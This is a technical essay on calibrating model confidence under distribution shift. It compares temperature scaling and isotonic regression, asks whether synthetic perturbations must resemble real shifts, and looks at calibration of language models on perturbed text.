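
At a temperature of 1.36, a threshold of 0.9 requires a margin of at least 2.98. At a temperature of 2.10, the same margin gives a confidence of 0.805, so lowering the threshold to 0.805 restores the old behaviour exactly. A developer who wants to maintain a certain coverage can find the new threshold without labels by ranking recent inputs by confidence and cutting at the desired share.

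The drawback is that the threshold can no longer be read as a probability of being right. A developer who derived 0.9 from the consequences of right and wrong answers can't derive 0.805 the same way, and needs labelled data to find out how accurate the answers above 0.805 are. Anyone who reads the scores directly, such as a doctor deciding whether to order a second scan, still sees 87% on answers that are right 95% of the time.

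With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with two inputs. The first has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and the second has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, the model is more confident about the first, by 57.6% to 51.2%. At 3, it is more confident about the second, by 42.8% to 41.1%. Raising the temperature increases the probabilities of weak rival classes more than those of strong ones, so confidence falls more on the first input, which has two moderately weak rivals, than on the second, which has one strong rival and one very weak one.

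Two inputs swap places if their confidences cross anywhere between the old temperature and the new one, which takes no special coincidence. So I don't think Rabanser and Papernot show that such swaps must be very rare by arguing that two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. Their experiments are better evidence. With three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the order of the answers about as far as before from the ideal of accepting every right answer before any wrong one. Averaging several networks improved the order more. For image classifiers, then, resetting the threshold should recover nearly all the lost coverage on familiar inputs at about the same accuracy.

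Isotonic regression causes a different problem for thresholds because it often makes different confidences equal, though it never reverses their order as long as every answer goes through the same map. If it maps 30% of inputs to a confidence of 0.88, the system must answer all of them or none, since no threshold can separate them.

Resetting the threshold also can't fix a poor ranking of answers by confidence. In the example, a threshold can separate drifted inputs from clean ones because the drifted inputs have smaller margins. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that confidence stopped tracking correctness as simulated cloud over the satellite images got thicker. Rejecting the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy less and less, until it no longer helped.

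### Why isotonic regression avoids most of the cost

In the two-class example, isotonic regression can adjust confidence on clean and drifted inputs separately. The raw confidence is 98.2% on clean inputs and 95.3% on drifted ones, so a step function can map the first to 95% and the second to 70%. With temperature scaling, a temperature high enough to lower 95.3% to 70% also lowers 98.2% to 76%.

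Something similar can happen with a whole pool of noisy images, where the answers with the highest raw confidence come mostly from clean and nearly clean copies. The step function can stay close to the clean fit for those answers and sharply cut confidence for answers with lower raw confidence.

Tomani and colleagues' results on ImageNet fit this account. Temperature scaling fitted on noise lost the whole in-domain benefit of calibration, as did its ensemble version. Isotonic regression fitted on noise was about as well calibrated on clean images as good maps fitted on clean data. The version of isotonic regression that never changes the predicted class came in between. It was slightly but consistently worse than ordinary isotonic regression on clean images, and much better than the temperature-based maps when the shift was small.

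Kim and Kwon later wrote that fitting on noise leaves clean images worse calibrated than before any correction, but their claim does not account for these results for isotonic regression.

Rigidity can't fully explain why the temperature-based maps did badly on clean images. Tomani and colleagues suggest it as the cause, since ordinary temperature scaling has one parameter and the ensemble version has four. But they also tested a map that applies temperature scaling and then isotonic regression, and it did about as badly as the other temperature-based maps, even though it ends with the same flexible step as isotonic regression alone. Their appendix recommends both this combination and plain isotonic regression to developers who care most about familiar inputs, although their own results favour plain isotonic regression for that purpose.

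Isotonic regression needs enough validation data. When Tomani and colleagues fitted it on noisy images from small CIFAR-10 validation sets, accuracy fell substantially. With larger sets, accuracy recovered and calibration improved. The ten noisy copies do not replace additional images, because they all show the same objects with the same labels. For developers who cannot allow any prediction to change, Tomani and colleagues recommend the accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression or ensemble temperature scaling.

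### Where no calibration map can help

If the margin in the example instead stays at 4 while drift still lowers accuracy to 70%, clean and drifted inputs have the same raw confidence of 98.2%. A calibration map uses only that confidence as input, so any map, however flexible, must give both kinds of input the same corrected confidence. On an equal mix, the best value is 82.5%, which is 12.5 points too low for the clean inputs and 12.5 points too high for the drifted ones. These errors cancel, so ECE over the whole mix is zero.

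Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate grouping loss, the harm from such cases. For the Brier score, it is the average squared distance between the model's true chance of being right on each input and its average chance across inputs with the same confidence. Here it is 0.125 squared, or about 0.016. They found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, notably under distribution shift. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) looks for it in language models by dividing answers with the same confidence into subgroups and comparing their error rates.

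Complete overlap is an extreme case, but some overlap is hard to avoid because familiar inputs vary in difficulty. Suppose that a tenth of the clean inputs are harder than the rest, with a margin of 3 and an accuracy of 90%. The model's raw confidence on them is 95.3%, the same as on the drifted inputs, where it is right 70% of the time. If the fitting data contain equal numbers of the two groups, isotonic regression assigns both a confidence of 80%.

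The hard clean inputs are now underconfident by 10 points. They make up only a tenth of familiar traffic, so they add just 1 point to its ECE, and a developer who looks only at that average could easily miss the problem. Even when isotonic regression appears to do almost no harm on clean data, it may still worsen calibration on the harder familiar inputs, which are often the ones people want to check.

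### Models that start out underconfident

The case for softening assumes that the model is overconfident, or will be once drift begins. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, though more accurate than three more established models. The newer models date from 2022 and 2023 and had learned from very large image collections before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. A temperature fitted on clean images reduced its ECE to 0.016.

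In a two-class example of such a model, a margin of 1.2 gives 77% confidence, but accuracy is 86.2%. The correct temperature is therefore 0.66, which raises confidence. If a developer assumes that all networks are overconfident and applies a temperature of 1.5 as a precaution, confidence falls to 69%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar inputs grows from 9 points to 17.

A proper fit on mixed data would avoid this mistake, because the result depends on the errors in that data. Suppose drift lowers the margin to 1 and accuracy to 70%.

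| Fit | Temperature | Clean confidence (86% right) | Drifted confidence (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.66 | 86% | 82% |
| Equal mix | 0.84 | 81% | 77% |
| No correction | 1 | 77% | 73% |

Even the equal mix raises confidence here, and the uncorrected model is the least confident of the three. The developer of an underconfident model therefore has to decide how much to sharpen it. In this example, the clean fit has a lower log loss than the uncorrected model unless more than about 40% of the traffic is drifted.

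The real models behaved similarly. As synthetic corruption of the ImageNet photographs increased, the newer models' ECE fell, because their accuracy dropped towards their low confidence. Their ECE also fell on ImageNet-V2, where the photographs are new and uncorrupted, by 0.022 to 0.037, while the established models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. For EVA, fitting a temperature on clean images removed the underconfidence that had offset its loss of accuracy under drift, so at the two heaviest levels of corruption its ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no correction.

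A developer can't count on this protection with other kinds of images. *Beyond Overconfidence* also fine-tuned four of the architectures, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, on medical images. Corrupting photographs of skin lesions raised calibration error along with classification error for all four, as happens with older networks. Underconfidence on ImageNet therefore seems to come from how the models were trained, and fine-tuning on a different kind of image can remove its benefits.

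Other medical models are underconfident on familiar data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for two networks that detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. All four temperatures were between 0.74 and 0.82. On X-rays from a different collection, these temperatures changed ECE only slightly and in no consistent direction, but raised the networks' confidence in their wrong answers.

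The paper treats this last result as a safety problem with temperature scaling. It is a real drawback, but any temperature below 1 raises confidence in every answer, right or wrong, so the result was certain before the test. A temperature of 10 would look excellent by the same measure because it would give every answer low confidence. Log loss and the Brier score are fairer tests because they also penalize low confidence in right answers.

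Developers can tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident by comparing its average confidence with its accuracy on clean validation data. Language models need this check just as much, because they can err in either direction. An overconfident model needs a higher temperature even without drift, and preparing for drift raises it further. An underconfident model needs a lower temperature on clean data but a higher one to prepare for drift, so a cautious developer may do best to correct only part of the underconfidence.

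## Whether a perturbation has to resemble the real shift

Fitting a calibration map on perturbed data makes sense only if the perturbed inputs resemble the later ones in some way. They might look alike to a person, as simulated fog looks like fog, or the network might make the same pattern of errors on both, so that a given raw confidence corresponds to the same accuracy. A calibration map needs only the matching pattern of errors, although people who argue about synthetic data often confuse the two kinds of resemblance.

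### Looking alike and erring alike

With enough perturbed examples, a flexible map such as isotonic regression learns $a_{\text{perturbed}}(s)$, the network's accuracy at each raw confidence $s$. The right value after drift is $a_{\text{drifted}}(s)$, so the corrected confidence is wrong by

$$a_{\text{perturbed}}(s) - a_{\text{drifted}}(s)$$

The map transfers perfectly if this difference is zero at every $s$, no matter what the perturbed images look like. Visual likeness doesn't compensate for a nonzero difference.

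Suppose a network reads road signs, and in real fog its raw confidence is 95% on half of them and 75% on the other half. Its raw confidence splits the same way under each of three perturbations.

| Images | Accuracy at 95% raw confidence | Accuracy at 75% raw confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real fog | 80% | 60% |
| Simulated fog | 92% | 70% |
| Pixel noise | 80% | 60% |
| Blur | 90% | 50% |

A calibration map fitted on simulated fog leaves confidence 12 and 10 points too high on real fog, even though simulated fog looks the most like it. Pixel noise looks nothing like fog, yet fitting on it gives exactly the right map. Blur matches real fog in average confidence (85%) and overall accuracy (70%), but its map is 10 points too high for half the signs and 10 points too low for the rest.

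A perturbation that lowers accuracy by as much as the real shift does can still produce the wrong calibration map. Afrin and Shihab found something similar with language models as judges. The difference in accuracy between two tasks correlated only 0.25 with how badly a map transferred (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). The correlation was 0.09 when another model wrote the answers to be judged.

Temperature scaling requires less resemblance between the perturbation and the real shift because it fits only one number. Very different datasets can lead to the same temperature, so data unrelated to the drift can easily give a good one.

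### Fitting on photographs unrelated to the task

Kim and Kwon's energy-based method relied on outside images, and Roschewitz and colleagues asked whether its gains came from the method or from the images. Their study covers 420 image classifiers and eight tasks, making it the largest test of calibration maps under natural shift described here.

| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 (photographs) | 17 | Different sub-types of the same classes |
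| Entity30 (photographs) | 30 | Different sub-types of the same classes |
| Wildlife camera images | 182 | Camera locations and how common each species is |
| DomainNet | 345 | From photographs to clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients and how common disease is |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Equipment, patients and how common disease is |
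| Tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining |

For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four or five large pretrained networks, using five different training losses. They fitted four kinds of calibration map to each network: temperature scaling, two forms of isotonic regression and the energy-based method. They fitted each map twice, once on the validation set alone and once on that set plus photographs of surfaces and patterns from the Textures dataset.

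A texture belongs to none of the classes, so for every map except the energy-based one, Roschewitz and colleagues labelled it with equal probability for every class (1/17 each in Living17). Every texture on which the network is at all confident therefore pushes the temperature up.

Maps fitted with textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and the Brier score. The difference between fitting with and without textures was statistically significant. Among maps fitted with textures, the choice of map made no significant difference, and plain temperature scaling was the most consistent. Results were similar for the pretrained networks, which were better calibrated to begin with. For those networks, temperature scaling with textures had the best average of in-domain and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

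The textures often made calibration worse on familiar images. The trade-off appeared on five tasks: Living17, Entity30, eye disease, tissue slides and chest X-rays.

Roschewitz and colleagues also compared how one of the networks represented the textures and the task images. The textures were much closer to the task images for some tasks than for others, but the benefit did not depend on how close they were. This comparison is only rough because it uses a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances. Still, using photographs of patterned surfaces improved calibration on mammograms from new scanners, even though the photographs look nothing like mammograms. This is evidence against the idea that fitting data must look like the drift.

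### Matched errors or just softer confidence

It is less clear that the networks err on textures the way they err on drifted images. Fitting on textures may just have raised a temperature that was too low.

Take the two-class model again, with a margin of 4 and 95% accuracy on clean inputs, and a margin of 3 and 70% accuracy on drifted ones. Suppose the textures have a margin of 3 too, and that the developer adds $r$ of them per validation image. The fitted temperature solves

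$$4\,(p_{\text{clean}} - 0.95) + 3r\,(p_{\text{texture}} - 0.5) = 0$$

| Textures per 100 validation images | Temperature | Clean confidence (95% right) | Drifted confidence (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 1.61 | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| 30 | 2.02 | 87.9% | 81.6% |
| 100 | 3.12 | 78.3% | 72.3% |

The equation doesn't depend on what the pictures show. Any inputs that give the network a margin of 3 would have the same effect, and the developer can reach almost any temperature above 1.36 by choosing how many pictures to use. The equation doesn't depend on the drifted inputs either, so the developer can't tell from the fit when to stop adding pictures.

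Roschewitz and colleagues tried several proportions of textures, checked calibration on both familiar and shifted test images, and chose one texture for every ten validation images. They report that the best amount varied between tasks, and that 10% was a good compromise for most maps and tasks. Choosing the amount this way was sensible for comparing methods, but a developer preparing for unknown drift has no labelled shifted test images. The 10% figure is therefore a rule of thumb from these eight tasks, and a developer working on a new task should probably expect slightly worse results than the study's.

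Several of their other results also suggest that the benefit comes from softening. The energy-based method, which softens some inputs more than others, did no better than a single temperature for all inputs. Changing the training loss worked about as well, without any outside images. One of their five losses combines label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than 100% for the correct class, with a term that rewards spread-out probabilities. Without any calibration map, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift of the five losses on seven of the eight tasks for networks trained from scratch, and on Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of the standard loss. Under shift, its uncorrected probabilities were not significantly different from those of maps fitted with textures. That is only weak evidence that the two are equal, but these networks were not exposed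 to textures and had only lower confidence in common with the other group.

The most informative results come from ensembles. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the probabilities of three networks, adding textures to the calibration fit often made calibration under shift worse, notably for eye disease, mammograms and tissue slides, and it harmed calibration even more on familiar images. Averaging already lowers confidence where the networks disagree. If two networks give answer A 90% and the third gives it 10%, the average is 63%. Adding textures then lowers confidence that may already be low enough. If the textures had made the calibration map reflect how networks fail under drift, we would expect some of that benefit to remain after averaging.

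The order of the steps also mattered, apparently for the same reason. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift, but on most tasks in-domain calibration was better when the temperature was fitted after averaging, presumably because the fit undid the extra softness. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ensembles of pretrained networks, each with its own temperature fitted in the ordinary way, without textures. But *Beyond Accuracy* found that ensembles helped only partly with satellite images under heavy simulated cloud and left large errors.

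Multiplying each clean temperature by a fixed number, such as 1.2, and comparing the result with the texture fit would have settled much of this, but Roschewitz and colleagues did not run that simple control. They also did not test maps fitted on perturbed images, so their study doesn't show whether noise or blur would have worked better than the textures.

"Most models needed softening" has to mean that they needed softer confidence than the clean fit gave them. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that for newer, underconfident image models, calibration maps fitted on clean data gave higher ECE on ImageNet-V2 than no correction. Textures would probably have helped there too, by making the fit sharpen confidence less. They should worsen calibration where drift makes the task easier, as it did with Zollo and colleagues' cell images.

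Density-aware calibration measures distance from the training images, so it depends more directly on how the network represents inputs. In Roschewitz and colleagues' tests, it substantially improved calibration on mammograms, worsened it under shift for some maps on tissue slides, and had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. A darker X-ray or a slide with an unfamiliar stain may be far from the training images in the network's representation without being harder to classify.

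### Robustness to synthetic and natural shifts

Critics of synthetic data usually cite research on accuracy. The standard reference is from 2020, when Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so they measured what they call effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted set beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

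$$\rho = \text{accuracy}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{accuracy}_{\text{standard}})$$

Here $\beta$ is the trend line through models trained without special measures. If models with 80% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 68% on the shifted set, a model that gets 80% on ImageNet and 70% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Models that were robust to synthetic corruptions in this sense were hardly more robust to the natural shift of ImageNet-V2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool the network. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted natural robustness better than robustness to other corruptions, but models trained on brightness changes or blur were not substantially more robust to new datasets. Only training on much more varied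 data helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't always work.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that whether synthetic corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts depends on which corruptions one picks. They took 40 corruptions and grouped them by whether training on one made a network robust to another. This gave six categories, roughly spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortions and a mixed group. They then drew thousands of random sets of corruptions and checked how well a model's loss of accuracy on each set predicted its loss on five natural test sets.

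| Corruptions in the set | Average correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|
| 6, from two categories | 0.668 |
| 6, from three categories | 0.694 |
| 6, from all six categories | 0.716 |
| 12, from four categories | 0.720 |
| 12, from all six categories | 0.740 |
| 18, from all six categories | 0.748 |

Sets with more categories, more corruptions and an even balance between categories were better predictors. Two widely used sets, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, averaged 0.702 and 0.650, both below the best mixed sets. ImageNet-V2 was the only dataset on which the standard sets predicted better, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

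These correlations are much higher than Taori and colleagues' 0.24, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the drop in accuracy without subtracting a trend line. Their 21 models ranged from a small ResNet-18 to very large networks trained on huge image collections. Better networks tend to lose less accuracy under any shift, so part of the 0.7 probably reflects overall model quality. Comparing the correlations between sets is more informative than looking at their size, and the differences between sets are modest.

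Both studies give indirect evidence about calibration. They rank networks by accuracy, while a calibration map depends on how confidence relates to accuracy within one network. Even if a network ranked first on noisy images and last on sketches, a map fitted on the noisy images could still calibrate it on sketches.

Guillory and colleagues come closer, because they fitted their predictors of accuracy on synthetic corruptions and tested them on natural shifts. Two of these predictors happen to match the two meanings of resemblance. The Fréchet distance measures how different the new images are in the network's internal features, while the drop in average confidence measures how the network responds to them.

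The drop in confidence and the Fréchet distance tied on unfamiliar synthetic corruptions, with an average error of 3.9 percentage points. On natural shifts, the drop in confidence was off by 5.0 points, while the Fréchet distance did worse than the 9.2-point error from using average confidence as the accuracy estimate. This is the best evidence here for fitting on perturbations that don't resemble the drift, but the fitted line predicts only overall accuracy, and a calibration map requires more than that.

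The same paper reports cases where the relation does not hold. On the deliberately misleading photographs of ImageNet-A, the line fitted on synthetic corruptions was off by 38.9 points. A line fitted on other natural shifts did better but was still off by 29.3 points. Even among synthetic corruptions, the line predicted accuracy less well than average confidence did for two of the eight kinds, both of them blurs.

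The line also helped much less with networks trained with synthetic corruptions, and it didn't help at all with one of them. Guillory and colleagues suspect that such training changes how a network reacts to corruptions specifically. If so, developers who fit calibration maps on noise have reason to check whether the network was already trained with noise. A network trained that way will look safer on the fitting data than it will be on a new kind of drift. Raising the noise until accuracy falls, as Tomani and colleagues do, guards against fitting on data that are too easy, but it can't restore the pattern of errors the network would have had without such training.

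### Tests from 2025

Newer tests have not settled the matter, but they show more clearly that visual resemblance is a poor guide. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear-weather dataset. They used 15 synthetic corruptions of medium strength and real photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog.

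| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow very well, even though the two look quite different to a person. Synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog poorly. Synthetic frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the scene, predicted it much better, so a developer choosing by name or by eye would have picked the wrong perturbation for fog.

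Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for comparing networks. Like Laugros and colleagues, they correlate raw performance, so a network that is better at everything raises the correlation. They also tested only one corruption strength, and *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of networks can change with strength, giving seven levels of changed contrast as an example.

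*CNS-Bench* gives some evidence that synthetic images can help with natural shifts if they vary in the right ways. It fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and its own synthetic images, which improved accuracy on a real shifted dataset without a significant loss on ImageNet. However, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models do well on controlled shifts but often less well on real datasets. Pretraining raised a ResNet-50's score by about 22 points on controlled datasets and by 15 on real ones. The gain on real datasets is still large, but measuring only controlled shifts would have overstated it.

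None of these three papers measured calibration. It would help to plot accuracy against raw confidence for a single network, with one curve for each perturbation and one for each natural shift. A developer can draw the perturbation curves before drift begins. If noise, blur, rotation and changed colours give nearly the same curve at the same overall accuracy, the choice among them hardly matters, and there is some reason to hope that natural drift will follow the same curve. If the curves differ, a map fitted on any one perturbation relies on natural drift following that perturbation's curve.

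### Typos in machine translation

Researchers had the same argument a few years earlier about small translation models, though they measured accuracy instead of calibration. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested models that read words letter by letter. They created synthetic errors by swapping letters, scrambling the letters within words and replacing letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. For natural errors, they replaced words with real misspellings recorded in Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, wherever one was available.

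The table shows BLEU scores for one model that translated German into English. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Errors in the training text | BLEU on text with natural errors |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Keyboard typos | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words | 14.5 |
| Scrambled words and keyboard typos | 15.6 |
| Natural errors | 34.6 |

On clean text, the model trained without errors scored 34.8. Training on natural errors therefore recovered almost all of the lost score, while training on synthetic errors recovered almost none. The model trained on keyboard typos scored 33.3 on keyboard typos, so it had learned to handle the errors it saw. Belinkov and Bisk went through about 40 of the German errors by hand and found that 34% were phonetic misspellings, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% left letters out, neither of which their synthetic noise included.

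Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, showed that better synthetic noise does help. They trained on text in which 60% of the words were unchanged and each of the rest had one letter deleted, inserted or replaced, or two neighbouring letters swapped. On German text with as many natural errors as possible, this raised BLEU from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. It recovered about 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

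Their tests of single noise types explain much of the disagreement. In German, deletions alone added 4.9 points, insertions 2.5 and swaps 1.6, while replacements slightly lowered the score. Belinkov and Bisk had used swaps and replacements but no deletions or insertions. The two teams also used different kinds of model and different amounts of noise, so noise type may not be the whole explanation.

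Deletions resemble a common human error, which supports the view that noise should look real. But insertions were the second most helpful type of noise, even though they were much rarer in Belinkov and Bisk's sample. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that both work because they shift the letters that follow, which forces the model to rely less on exact positions. If that is right, the noise's effect on the model is again what matters.

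The same training had no clear effect on social media text. On Reddit posts, BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. The posts contained few spelling mistakes. They were hard to translate because of new words, borrowed English, loose grammar and emoticons, which random letter changes don't produce. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) instead imitated the noise found in social media text, partly with rules and partly by learning from examples, and recovered some of the lost quality.

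Random typos might still give a usable temperature for Reddit posts, because a calibration map, unlike a translation model, doesn't have to learn to interpret the misspelled words. This would work only if the model were about as overconfident on misspelled words as on new ones, and none of the translation studies measured confidence.

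## Perturbed text and the shifts that language models meet in use

Two papers from November 2026 measured both confidence and accuracy on perturbed text. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) perturbed support tickets and other short texts. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) perturbed sentence pairs and fictional patient notes. Both studied typed-decision models, a kind of language model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. These models read a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option, without writing any text. They work much like image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

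### Noise made of letters

Letters can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, but a program can raise the share of misspelled words step by step, much as Tomani and colleagues raise the variance of their noise until accuracy falls to chance. With typos, accuracy may never fall that far. The smallest model Delaunay tested, Tev1-0.8B, has 0.8 billion parameters and was 86.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Ten evenly spaced accuracy targets from there down to chance would be 5.9 points apart. Misspelling a fifth of the content words lowered the model's accuracy by 10 points, which is less than two of the nine steps. Larger models changed fewer of their answers.

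Perturbing text is more likely to make a label wrong than perturbing an image. A grainy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but one wrong letter turns "do not operate" into "do now operate", and swapping two digits turns a dose of 15 mg into 51 mg. Delaunay's program therefore did not alter words such as "not" and "never". When it added an irrelevant sentence, it rejected any candidate that shared content words with the claim under test.

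Keeping the old label after an edit that changes the answer makes the model look worse than it is. Suppose a program edits questions with two possible answers, and a tenth of the edits reverse the right answer. If the model is right on 80% of the edited questions, the old labels give it a score of

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

A calibration map fitted on these labels would leave confidence about 6 points too low. The problem grows as models become more accurate. A model that is right 98% of the time would score 88% on these labels, and more than four-fifths of its apparent mistakes would come from errors in the labels.

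### Several kinds of confidence

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested four ways to compute a model's confidence in an answer it gives after writing out its reasoning, using nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average ECE.

| Source of confidence | Maths | Science and general knowledge |
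|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, whole response | 0.102 | 0.293 |
| Average token probability, final answer only | 0.147 | 0.445 |
| Percentage that the model states | 0.135 | 0.401 |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 0.037 | 0.144 |

Agreement was by far the best calibrated, but 100 extra answers per question is more than most systems can afford.

The kind of confidence a developer uses also limits which calibration map they can fit. Temperature scaling needs logits or the full list of probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a stated percentage or a rate of agreement. Those need a map that acts on the number itself, such as isotonic regression. A developer also can't fit a map for one kind of confidence and use it for another, because the same shift can reduce the calibration error of one and increase that of the other. Delaunay measured Gemma 4 8B's token probabilities and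 stated probabilities on ordinary pairs of sentences and on pairs built to mislead. From the ordinary pairs to the misleading ones, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.286 to 0.144 for token probabilities but rose from 0.045 to 0.378 for stated probabilities. Part of this comes from accuracy, since the model also gave different answers depending on which kind of confidence was measured.

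Even a field named "confidence" may hold something else. In Laya, the model that Khan and Misri studied, and in four of Delaunay's five typed-decision models, that field holds

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln K}$$

for questions with a choice of $K$ options, where the entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the probabilities are. If three options have probabilities of 89.6%, 6.1% and 4.3%, the field reads 0.632. Anyone who took it for a probability would think the model 26 points less confident than it is.

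Rounding can also affect the estimated temperature. Khan and Misri had only probabilities rounded to four decimals, and many had become zero, so they replaced the zeros with a small number. They estimated that Laya's temperature had to rise by a factor of 4.2 to lower its confidence on questions with 12 options, but by a factor of only 2.25 when they used a larger replacement. ECE after the correction hardly depended on this choice, but developers should still record the raw logits if they can.

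### Too much confidence or too little

The language models in these studies err in both directions, and the same model can do so on different questions.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B, ordinary sentence pairs | 86.3% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Tev1-0.8B, misleading sentence pairs | 66.3% | 87.6% | +21.3 |
| Laya, questions with 3–5 options | 68.7% | 63.3% | −5.4 |
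| Laya, questions with 12 options | 72.2% | 94.7% | +22.5 |
| Laya, multilingual version, all questions | 64.5% | 83.6% | +19.1 |

Laya's settings cause part of its overconfidence on questions with 12 options. When a question has more than ten options, the software divides the logits by 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities.

Laya was overconfident on some question formats and underconfident on others, so its calibration errors partly cancelled when the formats were pooled. ECE was 0.073 over all 1,065 test items, but 0.143 when Khan and Misri computed it separately for each format and averaged the results. Fitting one temperature for all formats raised the overall ECE to 0.173. Log loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and most of these came from questions with 12 options. The fit therefore more than doubled the temperature for every question, including those on which Laya was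 already underconfident. Fitting on perturbed text that mixes question formats could worsen calibration in the same way.

Chatbots and reasoning models tend to be overconfident. Zollo and colleagues found that token probabilities were consistently too high in their tests, and that the error was larger on tasks where the models were less accurate. They also write that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoning model, tends to cause overconfidence. They base this on earlier papers and did not test the same models before and after post-training.

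Further training doesn't always make calibration worse. Xie and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's calibration worsened during fine-tuning, but the 30 versions of Laya that Khan and Misri fine-tuned had a median ECE of 0.059, compared with 0.143 for the released model. However, the same program generated their training and test data, which favours the fine-tuned versions. Khan and Misri also cite a benchmark, TypedBench, on which a commercial typed-decision model was systematically underconfident. Because Laya was sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident, a developer should compare average confidence with accuracy separately for each question format.

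### What each perturbation imitates

The common ways of perturbing text match some changes in use closely and others hardly at all.

| Perturbation | Change in use that it imitates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Hurried typing, badly scanned documents | Phonetic misspellings, slang, loose grammar |
| Upper case, or lower case without punctuation | Users who write that way, speech transcripts | Very little |
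| Truncation | Messages that hit a length limit | Questions that were vague from the start |
| Paraphrase | Other wordings of the same request | New users who want different things |
| Added distractors | Long inputs with irrelevant detail | Extra detail that bears on the answer |
| Noisy retrieved passages | A search tool that returns the wrong pages | Convincing pages that are out of date |
| Reordered options, reworded instructions | A new prompt format | Very little |

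Changes of prompt format are the easiest shifts to imitate because a program also makes them in real use. A developer who knows that the format will change can fit the calibration map on the new format itself. Format changes can greatly affect small models. In Delaunay's tests, shuffling the options changed 11.1% of Tev1-0.8B's answers, and adding a second question to the same request lowered its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about ordinary sentence pairs from 92.0% to 82.7%. Shuffling changed only 2.9% of the larger Tev1-4B's answers, and adding a question changed almost none.

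Delaunay added neutral sentences as distractors, while CaliDist uses false hints that an expert prefers another answer. A bad passage from a search tool probably falls between the two in how misleading it is, because it is usually on the right subject. Retrieved passages also bring back the problem with labels, since a newer passage may correctly contradict the recorded answer.

None of the perturbations in the table changes a question's topic, for example from billing to tax law. They also don't reproduce what makes a question hard. Deleting half of a question removes information, whereas a hard question is complete but requires knowledge the model lacks. These two problems may affect confidence quite differently. Finlay and colleagues found with SimpleQA that a model can stay far too confident on hard questions.

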